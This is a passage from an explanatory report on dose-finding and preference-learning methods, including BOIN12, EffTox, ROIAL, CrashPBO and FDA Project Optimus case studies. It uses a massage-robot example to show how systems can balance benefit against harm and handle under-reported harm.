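| SafeOpt | A limit, and the chance that any trial in the run exceeds it | With a 5% chance, one run in 20 may include an overshoot |
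| SAFE-BOCP | A limit, and the share of trials that may exceed it | Violations of any size, up to that share |

Capping the risk of each decision still lets the risk build up over a run. Lee's trials made 14 dose decisions after the first cohort. With a 5% cap on each, the expected number of cohorts above the MTD can be as high as 0.7, even if the model is right. When Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with an algorithm that controls the risk of each trial separately, they had to divide the 10% risk permitted for the whole run by the number of trials. At 0.1% per trial, that algorithm became so cautious that it failed to find the best setting.

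The appropriate kind of limit depends on the harm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* points out that known limits are easy to respect, because the designers can exclude unsafe settings before the experiment. If the company knows what force bruises people, it should build that limit into the robot rather than let an algorithm search for it. Below that force, where a mistake means a few unpleasant minutes, it can accept some violations in return for faster learning. Fiedler and colleagues likewise say that when a robot can crash without damage and a few failures are acceptable, an algorithm designed to avoid all failures is not the best choice.

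## Is the most a person can tolerate the amount that person wants?

Often it isn't, as cancer researchers learned from their own drugs. Classical trials could look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) alone because the benefit of chemotherapy usually increased with the dose.

The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) says that patients and doctors accepted severe side effects because they had few other options against a deadly disease, and that companies usually gave the maximum tolerated dose, or a dose close to it, in later trials.

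Most newer cancer drugs are *targeted*, meaning they block a particular molecule that the tumour depends on. Once a drug has occupied nearly all of its target, a higher dose has little left to block. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* (Zettler, 2024) gives the example of ibrutinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved at 420 mg a day. An early study found that about 175 mg was enough to occupy the whole target in an average adult. In a later study, patients stepped down to as little as 140 mg and the drug still occupied more than 95% of the target. Researchers have yet to confirm that the lower doses control the cancer equally well, but many patients can't tolerate the approved dose, and in one study 41% stopped taking the drug for that reason.

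The benefit of such a drug levels off as the dose rises, while the harm keeps increasing. Liu, Yuan and Bekele (2024), in *The Backfill i3+3 Design for Dose-Finding Trials in Oncology*, call the dose with the greatest benefit and the least harm the *optimal biological dose*. If benefit stops growing below the MTD, the optimal dose is lower than the MTD. The case for stopping early is even stronger for a massage, because liking usually falls after its peak instead of staying flat.

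People also take targeted drugs for months or years. Mild diarrhoea doesn't count as a dose-limiting toxicity, but after a year of it a patient may stop taking the drug and lose its benefit. Even so, Zettler cites an analysis of 116 cancer drugs approved between 2010 and August 2021, in which the MTD was the recommended dose for nearly 40%.

### One dose that came down and one that stayed up

Niraparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, reached the market in 2017 at 300 mg a day, the MTD from a 3+3 trial. Zettler reports that 69% of the 367 patients who took it in the main trial had to drop to 200 mg because of side effects, and 35% later had to drop to 100 mg. The manufacturer then reanalysed the results and found that patients who weighed less than 77 kg or had few blood platelets were at particular risk. The drug held back the cancer about as long in patients who reduced the dose as in those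 who stayed on 300 mg. Since 2020 the label has recommended 200 mg for the patients at risk.

This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the patients whose doses were lowered were those who had reacted strongly to the drug. They may have had more of it in their blood to begin with, so a lower dose could have been enough for them but not for others.

Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen, did get a randomised comparison. The FDA approved it provisionally in 2021 at 960 mg a day and required Amgen to test 240 mg as well. Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues, in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*, report these results:

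| | 960 mg (104 patients) | 240 mg (105 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank enough to count as a response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |

Quadrupling the dose raised the amount of drug in the blood only 1.3-fold. The ASCO Post's *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus* argues that the body can't absorb more, so the higher dose can't work better. This goes a bit too far, since blood levels did rise somewhat. Amgen's *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* cites the higher response rate and longer survival at 960 mg as reasons to keep that dose. But with about 100 patients per group, the 95% interval for the difference in response rates runs from 4 percentage points in favour of the low dose to 20 in favour of the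 high one, so the trial can't settle whether the higher dose works better.

According to CancerNetwork (2024), the FDA accepted the comparison and the higher dose, 960 mg, still remained the standard, though Amgen has to complete another study by February 2028 to support full approval. KFF Health News' *Amgen Plows Ahead With Costly, Highly Toxic Cancer Dosing Despite FDA Challenge* notes that keeping the higher dose protects 75% of the company's revenue from the drug, and that the FDA seems to have no power to force a change.

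### Project Optimus

The FDA started Project Optimus in 2021 to settle such questions before approval. The project's web page says that drug developers too often begin their decisive trials without knowing enough about the dose. The final guidance, published in August 2024, recommends randomising patients between several doses and comparing how well each one works and how many patients can keep taking it. The trial should be large enough to assess each dose but doesn't have to show a statistically significant difference between them, so a team may still have to choose on evidence as uncertain as sotorasib's. The FDA also suggests hiding the dose from patients and doctors, because they may expect more from a higher one. A massage company would have the same reason to hide the level from its customers.

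The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can stop a trial if the developer hasn't justified the dose. The agency has much less influence after approval. Zettler cites an FDA analysis of dose studies required after approval. These studies took a median of six years, and 11 completed requirements led to new doses for only five drugs.

Trial designs are adapting. *A Comparative Evaluation of Bayesian Model-Assisted Two-Stage Designs* (2025) describes trials that use phase I to select several candidate doses instead of one. In phase II, researchers randomly assign patients to these doses and choose between them using both benefit and harm. Liu and colleagues add *backfilling*, in which some patients receive lower doses that already look safe while another cohort tests a higher one. This provides more data on whether the lower doses are enough. Practice is changing more slowly, and AACR's *Key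 Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* still describes parts of clinical research as lagging behind the new drugs.

### BOIN12 scores four outcomes

BOIN12 extends the BOIN design by recording whether each person benefited as well as whether they had a harm event. This gives four possible outcomes. Benefit without harm scores 100, and harm without benefit scores 0. The designers choose scores for the other two.

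Suppose the massage company counts enjoyment as the benefit and a stop as the harm. It gives 40 points to a massage that the customer didn't enjoy but didn't stop either, and 60 to one that the customer enjoyed but that ended in a stop. This isn't a contradiction, because a stop includes pain the next day. The stop rates are the same as before, and 60%, 55% and 45% of customers enjoy levels 2, 3 and 4. If enjoyment and stops are independent, the average score at level 2 is

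100 × (0.6 × 0.9) + 40 × (0.4 × 0.9) + 60 × (0.6 × 0.1) + 0 × (0.4 × 0.1) = 72

| Pressure level | Enjoyed, no stop (100) | Not enjoyed, no stop (40) | Enjoyed, stop (60) | Not enjoyed, stop (0) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% | 72 |
| 3 (the MTD) | 44% | 36% | 11% | 9% | 65 |
| 4 | 31.5% | 38.5% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 55 |

Level 2 is best, although customers can tolerate level 3. A trial designed only to find the highest tolerable level would target level 3, where twice as many customers stop the massage as at level 2, and fewer enjoy it.

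During a trial, the company doesn't know these rates. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* describes how BOIN12 sets the level for the next cohort. If the observed harm rate is above BOIN's upper boundary, the next cohort gets the level below. Otherwise, it gets whichever of the current level and its neighbours has the highest *desirability score*, a ranking based on the results so far. Once six people have tried the current level, the design also rules out going up if the harm rate is above the lower boundary.

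The researchers can print the desirability scores in advance, which *BOIN12* (2020) presents as one of the design's main attractions. In a table for a toxicity limit of 35%, an untried level scores 60. A level that three people have tried without harm scores 55 if one of them benefited and 76 if two did. Suppose the massage company used this table. If none of three customers stops at level 1 and one enjoys it, the company tries level 2. If none of three customers stops at level 2 and two enjoy it, the company stays at that level, because its score of 76 is higher than level 1's 55 and the untried level 3's 60.

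BOIN would have gone up to level 3, as it always does after three customers without a stop. BOIN12 can avoid some overshoot because it also counts whether people are already happy. But with only three customers, a cohort that happens to be happy could keep the company for a while at a level that isn't the best.

U-BOIN, a related design, runs an ordinary BOIN trial until enough people have tried one of the levels, and only then scores the levels on both benefit and harm to choose among them. Like StageOpt, it first raises the level without using data on enjoyment. It also needs more people than a trial designed only to find the MTD.

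### EffTox draws a curve of equal value

EffTox, an older design proposed by Thall and Cook in 2004, scores each level by its rates of benefit and harm instead of scoring each person's outcome. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017) describe using it for ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*. EffTox fits one curve to harm, which normally rises with the dose, and another to benefit, which may rise and then fall. It also requires a judgement about which combinations of benefit and harm are equally good.

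In the Matchpoint trial, the team treated these three as equal: 40% of patients benefit and none are harmed; 50% benefit and 40% are harmed; and all benefit but 70% are harmed. A curve through these points has a value of 0, and better combinations have higher values, up to 1 for a drug that helps everyone and harms nobody. With benefit rate *E* and harm rate *T*, the value is

*u* = 1 − [((1 − *E*)/(1 − 0.4))ᵖ + (*T*/0.7)ᵖ]^(1/*p*)

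The exponent *p* sets how strongly the curve bends, and the three points fix it at 2.07. With the massage company's rates, the formula gives 0.32 for level 2, 0.20 for level 3 and about 0 for level 4. BOIN12's scores rank the levels in the same order.

EffTox also excludes doses that seem too harmful or too weak. In Matchpoint, the limits were a harm rate of at most 40% and a benefit rate of at least 45%. The trial started at the third of four doses because the doctors expected the lower two to be too weak, and the patients were too ill to lose time on them.

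The trade-off curve can also make the search fail. If it allows hardly any extra harm in return for a lot of extra benefit, the trial can get stuck at a low dose even when a higher one is better. Brock and colleagues point out that the example in the original 2004 paper had this flaw. Thall now advises designers to pick a reasonably steep curve instead of asking doctors which combinations they find equally good. This may improve the search, but the curve then no longer represents anyone's preferences.

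### Who sets the scores?

In the first massage example, the exact scores hardly matter, because level 2 has both the most enjoyment and the fewest stops of the three levels. They matter when people prefer something stronger. Suppose another group of customers likes firm pressure, and 40%, 55% and 60% of them enjoy levels 2, 3 and 4. The stop rates stay at 10%, 20% and 30%. Three ways of scoring the two middle outcomes then lead to three different choices:

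| Score for "enjoyed, stop" | Score for "not enjoyed, no stop" | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 67 | Level 2 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 64 | Level 3 |
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 62 | Level 4 |

No amount of data about massages can show which row is right. In BOIN12, clinicians provide the scores. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* that even a clinical team's own answers may not represent what it wants. While planning a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, they asked the doctors for three equally good combinations of benefit and harm. They then showed the doctors other pairs of combinations that EffTox treated as equal based on those answers, and the doctors strongly preferred the ones with more benefit. Scores for the four outcomes didn't match the doctors' preferences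 either, because at high rates of harm the doctors strongly preferred less harm. A designer can learn little about preferences elsewhere from a few answers near one point.

Patients may also disagree with doctors and with one another. Zettler cites a survey of 1,221 patients with metastatic breast cancer, in which 86% had experienced a significant side effect and 43% had missed at least one treatment because of side effects. Of those who then had a lower dose, 83% felt better. The Patient-Centered Dosing Initiative, a patient group, ran the survey and took it to the FDA. According to *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, in Precision Oncology News, the group's founder found the agency more receptive than she had expected.

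Patients who feel better on a lower dose may not be willing to accept a shorter life in return, though. In a study of the kidney cancer drug pazopanib, most patients preferred 600 mg with breakfast to 800 mg on an empty stomach, but the two gave equivalent amounts of drug in the blood, so the patients weren't giving anything up. Some patients do give up possible benefit to avoid side effects. Manski describes stopping a personal course of treatment after six of 13 planned doses because of side effects, without knowing how much the remaining doses would have helped. Other patients want more, like those who took the highest dose offered in the trial that let people choose.

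A single set of scores can't fit everyone. *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities* reviews a design that gives groups with different prognoses their own scores, so each group can have its own best dose. A company could do the same for customers who like firm massages and those who like gentle ones, and could ask them for the scores directly.

### Can enjoyment pay for harm?

One objection to any such score is that enough benefit can make up for any amount of harm. With the company's 60 and 40 points, the average score simplifies to

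60 × enjoyment rate + 40 × (1 − stop rate)

A rise of 10 percentage points in enjoyment therefore cancels out a rise of 15 points in stops. If 90% of customers enjoyed level 5, it would score 74, higher than level 2's 72 in the first example, and the company would choose a pressure that makes half its customers stop. Because the score is an average across customers, some customers' enjoyment can also offset other customers' pain.

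The usual solution is to set a separate limit on harm. BOIN12 chooses its final level only from those at or below the estimated maximum tolerated dose (MTD), so it would reject level 5 no matter how many people enjoyed it. Safe optimisers do something similar when they model liking and discomfort separately.

But a separate limit on harm protects people only if the trial enforces it early enough. Hall and colleagues simulated trials with four doses whose harm rates were 35%, 42%, 47% and 51%, while benefit rose from 55% to 90%. The limit was 40%, so only the lowest dose was acceptable. A design that combined outcome scores with this limit recommended the lowest dose in 15% of trials and the highest in 34%. It excluded a dose only once the probability that the dose was within the limit had fallen to 7.5%, and in a trial of 45 patients the evidence was rarely that strong. Escalation with overdose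 control is much stricter. With a 25% cap on the probability that a dose exceeds the limit, it requires at least a 75% probability that the dose is within it.

A stricter rule also makes a trial more likely to get stuck at a low dose. Hall and colleagues propose building the limit into the score instead, so that harm above a reference rate of 35% weighs more heavily than harm below it. This helped in some scenarios. In one, the new score found the best dose in 55% of trials, compared with 29% for the ordinary score. But in the dangerous scenario, even with the separate limit in place, 30% of trials still recommended the dose that harmed 51% of patients, a risk more acceptable for a massage company than for a cancer trial.

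The company could also set a limit on harm instead of weighing harm against benefit. *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* describes a version of continual reassessment for finding the dose with the greatest benefit among those with an acceptable harm rate. With a 20% limit, this would give level 2 to the first group of customers and level 3 to those who like firm pressure, and the company wouldn't need to score the middle outcomes. But the method ignores differences in harm below the limit, so it would choose a level that 61% of customers enjoy and 19% stop over one that 60% enjoy and 1% stop. Few customers would make that choice.

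## How can a system learn from comparisons, ratings and refusals?

A massage customer who can't decide whether a pressure deserves a 6 or a 7 can usually tell whether it felt better than the one before. Researchers call this kind of comparison, in which a person tries two settings and says which is better, a *duel*. Duels are good for finding out what someone likes best, but they don't show whether either setting was acceptable. A system that also has to avoid harm needs ratings or refusals as well.

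### Why comparisons are steadier than scores

A score depends on the person's standard, which can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured such a shift on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". They analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher too. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people had become harder to please without changing their minds about which answer was better. A massage customer's standard could plausibly drift too, though votes on text don't prove that it does.

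*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of asking people what they like. In the study, which the researchers wrote up in 2022, 360 participants helped an optimiser to summarise news articles or adjust photo colours. Those who rated one result at a time on a slider went through more rounds than those who compared two, and spent longer on each result. The researchers favoured an interface in which people rank several results and show how far apart they are. On the photo task, it led to higher estimated liking than any other interface, but on the text task its advantage over most of the others wasn't statistically clear. It would also suit a massage badly, because a customer feels one pressure at a time and would have to remember several to rank them.

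A duel has only two possible answers, so it carries less information than a score. But Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that, for common kernels, the number of duels needed to find a nearly best setting grows at the same rate as the number of scores needed. The number of duels can still be several times larger.

Each duel can also require two trials. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example of searching for the best avocado toast, where every question means eating more toast. It proposes comparing each new candidate with an earlier one, so that a duel needs only one new trial. A massage company could likewise ask a client to compare each new massage with an earlier one.

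### How a duel becomes evidence about liking

Suppose each setting has a true liking *f*, which nobody can observe, and that what the person feels on a given day is *f* plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever setting felt better. This is the *probit model*, and it gives

chance that A beats B = Φ[(*f*(A) − *f*(B)) / (√2 σ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and √2 appears because each experience has its own error. If a customer's true liking is 6 for level 1, 7 for level 2 and 6.5 for level 3, with an error of one point, they will pick level 2 over level 1 in 76% of duels and over level 3 in 64%.

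The company needs to reason in the other direction, from the answers to the liking curve. Suppose it thinks that the customer's ideal point is equally likely to be level 2, 3 or 4, and that liking falls by one point per level on either side. The customer then prefers level 3 to level 2, and level 3 to level 4:

| Ideal point | Chance that 3 beats 2 | Chance that 3 beats 4 | Probability after both duels |
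|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 24% | 76% | 19% |
| Level 3 | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| Level 4 | 76% | 24% | 19% |

The first duel alone can't distinguish an ideal point of 3 from one of 4, so the company has to let the customer try level 4. But a customer who clearly prefers level 2 to level 3 never needs to try level 4, if liking has a single peak. A search for the ideal point can therefore stop one step past it, even if the safety limit is much higher. This is an advantage over a search for the maximum tolerated dose.

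Real systems replace the three candidate curves with a Gaussian process, the model that safe optimisers use for scores. They also have to deal with ties. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) add to the model a band of differences too small to notice. With their parameter values, two equally liked levels of assistance produce a tie 55% of the time. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) counts a tie as one vote for each setting. Ou and colleagues discarded ties, which loses evidence that two settings are about equally good.

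### Two bad settings still produce a winner

The probit formula contains only the difference between the two likings, so subtracting five points from the liking for every level doesn't change the predicted answers. A customer who finds level 4 painful and level 5 worse will choose level 4, as will a customer who enjoys both but prefers the gentler one, and no number of duels can distinguish them.

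Chatbot Arena lets people reject both answers with a "both are bad" button. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements about AI answers, also let annotators mark neither answer as valid, but only for egregious faults. If both answers follow the request and merely need improvement, the annotators have to pick one. This rule is reasonable for training a chatbot to write better, but too strict for a massage robot, because people also need a way to report pressures that are merely unpleasant.

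Forcing people to choose can also produce misleading data when they have no decisive preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models how this can happen when a person holds several strong but conflicting priorities about how an automated decision rule should work. Something similar could happen with a customer who wants firm pressure for a stiff back and gentle pressure to fall asleep. The company would learn more if that customer could answer "it depends" than if they reluctantly chose level 3.

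### ROIAL asks people to label each setting

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, combined duels with labels for single settings. They worked with Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that lets people with paralysed legs walk without crutches. The gait depends on step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches. With 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values for these, there are 1,750 gaits. After each one, the wearer chose one of four labels:

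- *Very bad*: the gait feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it.
- *Bad*: the wearer dislikes it but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- *Neutral*: the wearer would be willing to try it again.
- *Good*: the wearer would be willing to walk with it for a long time.

Gaits in the lowest category form the *region of avoidance*. The wearer could also say whether the new gait was better than the previous one.

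The labels supply what duels lack, which is a fixed point on the liking scale. ROIAL assumes that three thresholds, *b*₁ to *b*₃, divide the scale into the four categories. The chance of label *y* for a gait with liking *f* is

*g*[(*b*ᵧ − *f*)/*c*] − *g*[(*b*ᵧ₋₁ − *f*)/*c*]

where *c* measures how unreliable the labels are, *b*₀ and *b*₄ are minus and plus infinity, and *g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). This S-shaped curve resembles the probit model's but allows for more large errors. Suppose the thresholds are 3, 5 and 7, and *c* is 0.5. A gait with a true liking of 6 then gets "neutral" 76% of the time, "bad" and "good" about 12% each, and "very bad" almost never.

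A choice between four labels can carry up to two bits of information, compared with one for a duel. But Li and colleagues expected the labels to be noisier, because the wearer has to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently. Adding more categories would increase the information in theory but make the labels harder to use reliably.

The search starts with a random gait. In each later round, the algorithm draws 500 gaits at random and removes those estimated to be likely very bad. It then picks the remaining gait whose label and comparison should reveal most about the liking curve. This calculation favours questions that the wearer can answer with some confidence, because a nearly random answer reveals little.

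Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits. The first 30 trained the model, and the last 10 tested its predictions. The researchers left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, and didn't tell the participants when the test began. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's label. All three people strongly disliked the lowest values of pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration, so a single gait for everyone would probably have suited some of them badly.

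"Within one category" is a weak standard, however. Someone who always guessed "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad". The test therefore shows little about how well ROIAL ranks acceptable gaits. It also left out the gaits predicted to be worst, so it hardly checks the boundary of the region to avoid. Li and colleagues report a lot of noise in the labels and say that firm conclusions would require tests with paralysed people. Many of those people have little feeling in their legs, so they might not notice a gait that is hurting them.

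### How much doubt should rule a setting out?

ROIAL keeps a gait as a candidate if

predicted liking + λ × standard deviation > *b*₁

In the experiment, λ was 0.45. Suppose gaits rated below 3 count as "very bad" and the model predicts a liking of 2.5 for a new gait, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding 0.45 standard deviations to the prediction gives 3.2, so ROIAL may try the gait, although the model gives a 63% probability that it is very bad. SafeOpt would subtract a margin instead, which would put the gait well below the threshold, so it would not try it.

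The rules are easier to compare if each is restated as the highest probability of an unacceptable setting that it permits, according to its own model:

| Rule | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a margin of two standard deviations | 2% |
| Overdose control with its usual cap | 25% |
| ROIAL with λ = −0.45 | 33% |
| ROIAL with λ = 0.45 | 67% |

Li and colleagues argue that safe exploration is too conservative when an occasional bad trial is tolerable, because it treats every unsafe action as a catastrophe. An optimistic search can also get past bad settings that would block SafeOpt. This matters for gaits, where four features interact and an awkward combination can lie between two comfortable ones.

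Predictive accuracy is a weaker reason to choose an optimistic version. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the version with λ = −0.45 predicted preferences between acceptable settings about as well as a search with no boundary, and predicted labels slightly better. It also tried fewer very bad settings than the optimistic versions.

An optimistic boundary is defensible if a bad trial is brief, does no lasting damage and ends as soon as the person objects. A pessimistic boundary is better if one trial can cause injury, or if the person can't feel or report what is happening. ROIAL's lowest label covers both "unsafe" and "uncomfortable", so a rule that tolerates a few uncomfortable trials would also tolerate a few unsafe ones.

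*XoNav* (2026) separates safety from comfort. The exoskeleton guides its wearer by resisting or steering the legs, and an optimiser looks for signals that are noticeable but comfortable. If a braking setting exceeds a fixed safety limit, the optimiser penalises it before the wearer feels it. Settings that pass can still fail if the wearer doesn't notice them, and settings are compared for comfort last. In tests with ten people, the braking signals followed a shared pattern, with the "stop" signal about five times as stiff as "slow down", while the steering signals needed individual tuning. Comfort can safely vary from person to person because the safety limit doesn't depend on anyone's comparisons.

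### CrashPBO ranks every refusal last

With labels, the person has to give a judgement after every trial. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) describe a less demanding method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*. The person compares settings as usual but can also reject one outright. They call a rejected trial a *crash*, whether a robot actually crashed or the person hated the result.

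CrashPBO turns each refusal into extra duels. If a customer has accepted levels 1, 2 and 3 and refuses level 4, the system records that level 4 lost to each of the other three. If the customer later accepts another setting, the system records a win for that setting over level 4. The probit model uses these results like real answers, which lowers its estimate of how much the customer likes level 4 and nearby levels. The method has no extra numbers to tune, but at least one of the first two settings must be acceptable, because otherwise there is no accepted setting to rank above the refused one.

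Menn and colleagues first tested CrashPBO on artificial functions in which about half of all settings were unacceptable. They compared it with the same optimiser without refusals:

| What each new trial competes with | Crashes per trial without refusals | With CrashPBO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best setting so far | 0.30 | 0.11 | 63% |
| The previous setting | 0.34 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Another new setting | 0.18 | 0.12 | 33% |

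The headline figure of 63% is therefore the largest of three. Comparing with the best setting so far also gave the fewest crashes overall and the best final result, so this comparison is the sensible choice if the person can remember that setting or try it again. The quality of the final setting improved only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is best.

In tests on real robots, three people tuned a small drone's backflip in 15 trials each. Each person had two or three crashes, and they ended up with a small flip, a round one and a fast one. A pendulum that had to swing itself upright failed in four of 20 trials with CrashPBO, eight without refusals and nine with random settings. With a weight added, it failed in six, eight and twelve. The third robot, a self-balancing unicycle, had four refusals in 20 trials on one course and three in 20 on another. These were small tests by members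 of one laboratory, and people watched or steered the robots but were not pressed on by them.

CrashPBO doesn't guarantee safety, and Menn and colleagues don't claim that it does. A refusal lowers a setting's rank, but no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable settings. The system can therefore infer that an untried level is probably worse than others, but not that it is probably too strong. Baek and colleagues' model has a similar gap. Their participants labelled levels of assistance as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, but the model uses these labels only to rank settings, and gives them less weight than real duels.

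A refusal also doesn't show whether a setting was too high or too low. On one of the unicycle's courses, the driver rejected three settings because the robot turned too slowly. A massage customer might refuse a pressure because it is too weak. If the company assumes every refusal means "too strong", it will lower the pressure for someone who wants more. With each refusal, it should record whether the pressure was too weak or too strong, and count only "too strong" as a harm event.

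### Letting people set their own limits

People who know something about their limits can state them directly. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025), users set a *soft bound*, which is a target, and a *hard bound*, which an acceptable result must not cross. In one example, a doctor planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer may want the bladder to receive less than 513 centigrays and refuse any plan that reaches 601. The system proposes a few plans, the doctor moves one bound, and the system proposes new ones.

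An expert used this method to plan radiation treatment for three past patients, with 30 minutes for each. The plans scored 1.11 on average, where 1 matches the plan the clinic had approved, compared with 0.80 when the expert could only compare pairs. This gain looks large, but it comes from one expert and three cases. In a separate test, 21 online workers chose magazine covers and rated the bounds as more expressive than pairwise comparisons (4.25 against 3.20 out of 5) but more effort (3.75 against 2.75).

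The method treats even the hard bound as an imprecise statement of what the user wants, and part of the method searches slightly beyond that bound in case a much better plan lies there. This is harmless on a screen, where a doctor can reject a plan before anyone receives it. A massage robot can't do the same, because it would have to exceed the customer's limit to find out whether the customer minds.

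A gentler way to use what people know is to let them suggest an improvement. *Coactive Preference-Guided Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Shao, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which a user picks the better of two outcomes and also describes a third that would be better than both. The system records the suggestion as the winner of two more duels, one against each outcome. Most customers could probably give an answer such as "Like the second one, but softer."

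### When people keep quiet about harm

Probit errors go in both directions, so more answers gradually cancel them out. Silence about harm goes in one direction only. Suppose the massage company's customers keep quiet about four in ten harm events:

| Pressure level | True stop rate | Reported stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 (the MTD) | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |

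With a target of 20%, the company will now tend to choose level 4, where the robot hurts 30% of customers. Testing more people will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Drug trials have this problem even though staff ask about side effects. In interviews for *Online monitoring of patient self-reported adverse events in early phase clinical trials*, patients and clinical staff described under-reporting as common, especially for mild symptoms. *Willingness to report treatment-related symptoms of immunotherapy among patients* gives the reasons 25 people with lung cancer had for not reporting symptoms. Eleven thought the symptom was too minor to mention, four weren't sure the treatment had caused it, and three feared doctors would take them off the treatment. In *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies*, Skommer, Gunesh and Polasek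 (2024) argue that healthy volunteers' personalities differ from those of the general population in ways that can affect what they report, though their argument rests largely on their experience of running such trials.

Politeness probably distorts refusals more than duels. If a customer adds two points to every score to be kind, the differences between levels and the answers to duels stay the same. But the same customer will avoid the label "very bad", which protects them. A system can therefore learn a polite person's ideal point quite accurately and still be wrong about their limit. Politeness can also bias duels if customers think the company hopes they will prefer the newer or stronger setting. Hiding the level, as the FDA suggests for drug doses, and varying the order should reduce this bias.

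Similarly, if a customer doesn't reply to the next-day question, the company shouldn't record the massage as painless. Leaving the customer out of the data is better, but still misleading if people in pain are less likely to reply.

A customer who objects late has already given the system false evidence. Suppose they put up with levels 3 and 4 and object only at level 5. CrashPBO would count levels 3 and 4 as accepted and give each a win over level 5. ROIAL would keep any "neutral" labels the customer had given out of politeness. Both would then underestimate how unpleasant level 4 was. The company could ask when the pressure first became too much and correct the earlier records, which is easier during the massage than a week later. Some of the trial patients waited until their next routine appointment to mention a symptom.

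People will also speak up sooner if they lose nothing by it. A patient who fears losing a cancer drug has a strong reason to stay silent. A customer with only a stop button has a similar but weaker reason, because pressing it ends the massage. A "softer" button would let the customer object and still get the rest of the massage.

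## Can a system find one person's limit instead of a group's average?

A system can find one person's limit if that person tries many levels and reacts clearly to them. Most phase I trials don't attempt this, because each volunteer gets only one level and the researchers estimate a harm rate for the group. That is enough to choose a dose that doctors will later prescribe to everyone. But a massage robot may work on the same customer every week, so it could learn how much pressure that customer tolerates.

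### Two meanings of a 20% stop rate

At level 3, 20% of the massage company's customers stop the robot. One explanation is *fixed limits*: for one customer in five, this pressure is always too much, and the other four never mind it. Another is *shared risk*: every customer has a 20% chance of stopping on any given day, perhaps because of a sore muscle or a bad night. If each customer has only one massage, the two explanations predict exactly the same data. They differ once customers come back:

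| 100 customers at level 3 | Fixed limits | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stops in the first massage | 20 | 20 |
| Expected stops in ten massages, if nobody's level changes | 200 | 200 |
| Customers who stop at least once in ten massages | 20 | 89 |
| Customers with no stop in their first five massages | 80 | 33 |

If customers have fixed limits, the company can prevent 180 of the 200 stops by lowering the pressure for the 20 sensitive customers after their first stop. It can't single anybody out if the risk is shared, because every customer is then equally likely to stop.

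The last row shows that a few trouble-free massages are weak evidence of safety. A customer with a 20% risk of stopping each massage still has a 33% chance of five trouble-free massages in a row. To show with 95% confidence that one customer's stop rate is below 20%, the company would need 14 trouble-free massages in a row. At one massage a week, this takes more than three months at a single level.

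The company can find out which explanation is closer to the truth, without hurting anyone twice, by inviting back only customers who were fine at level 3 and giving them level 3 again. None of them will stop if limits are fixed, but one in five will if the risk is shared, and the chance that 14 returning customers all get through is then 4%. Real customers are probably somewhere in between, with some more sensitive than others and all varying from day to day.

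### Raising the dose for one patient

Some cancer trials let a patient move to a higher dose, which researchers call *intrapatient dose escalation*. The protocol *Regional Chemotherapy in Locally Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* has seven doses, from 18 to 165 mg/m² a day. Patients who finish their first cycle without a dose-limiting toxicity may take the next dose up in later cycles, so those who start low still have a chance of getting an effective dose. Patients who move up still count only towards their original cohort.

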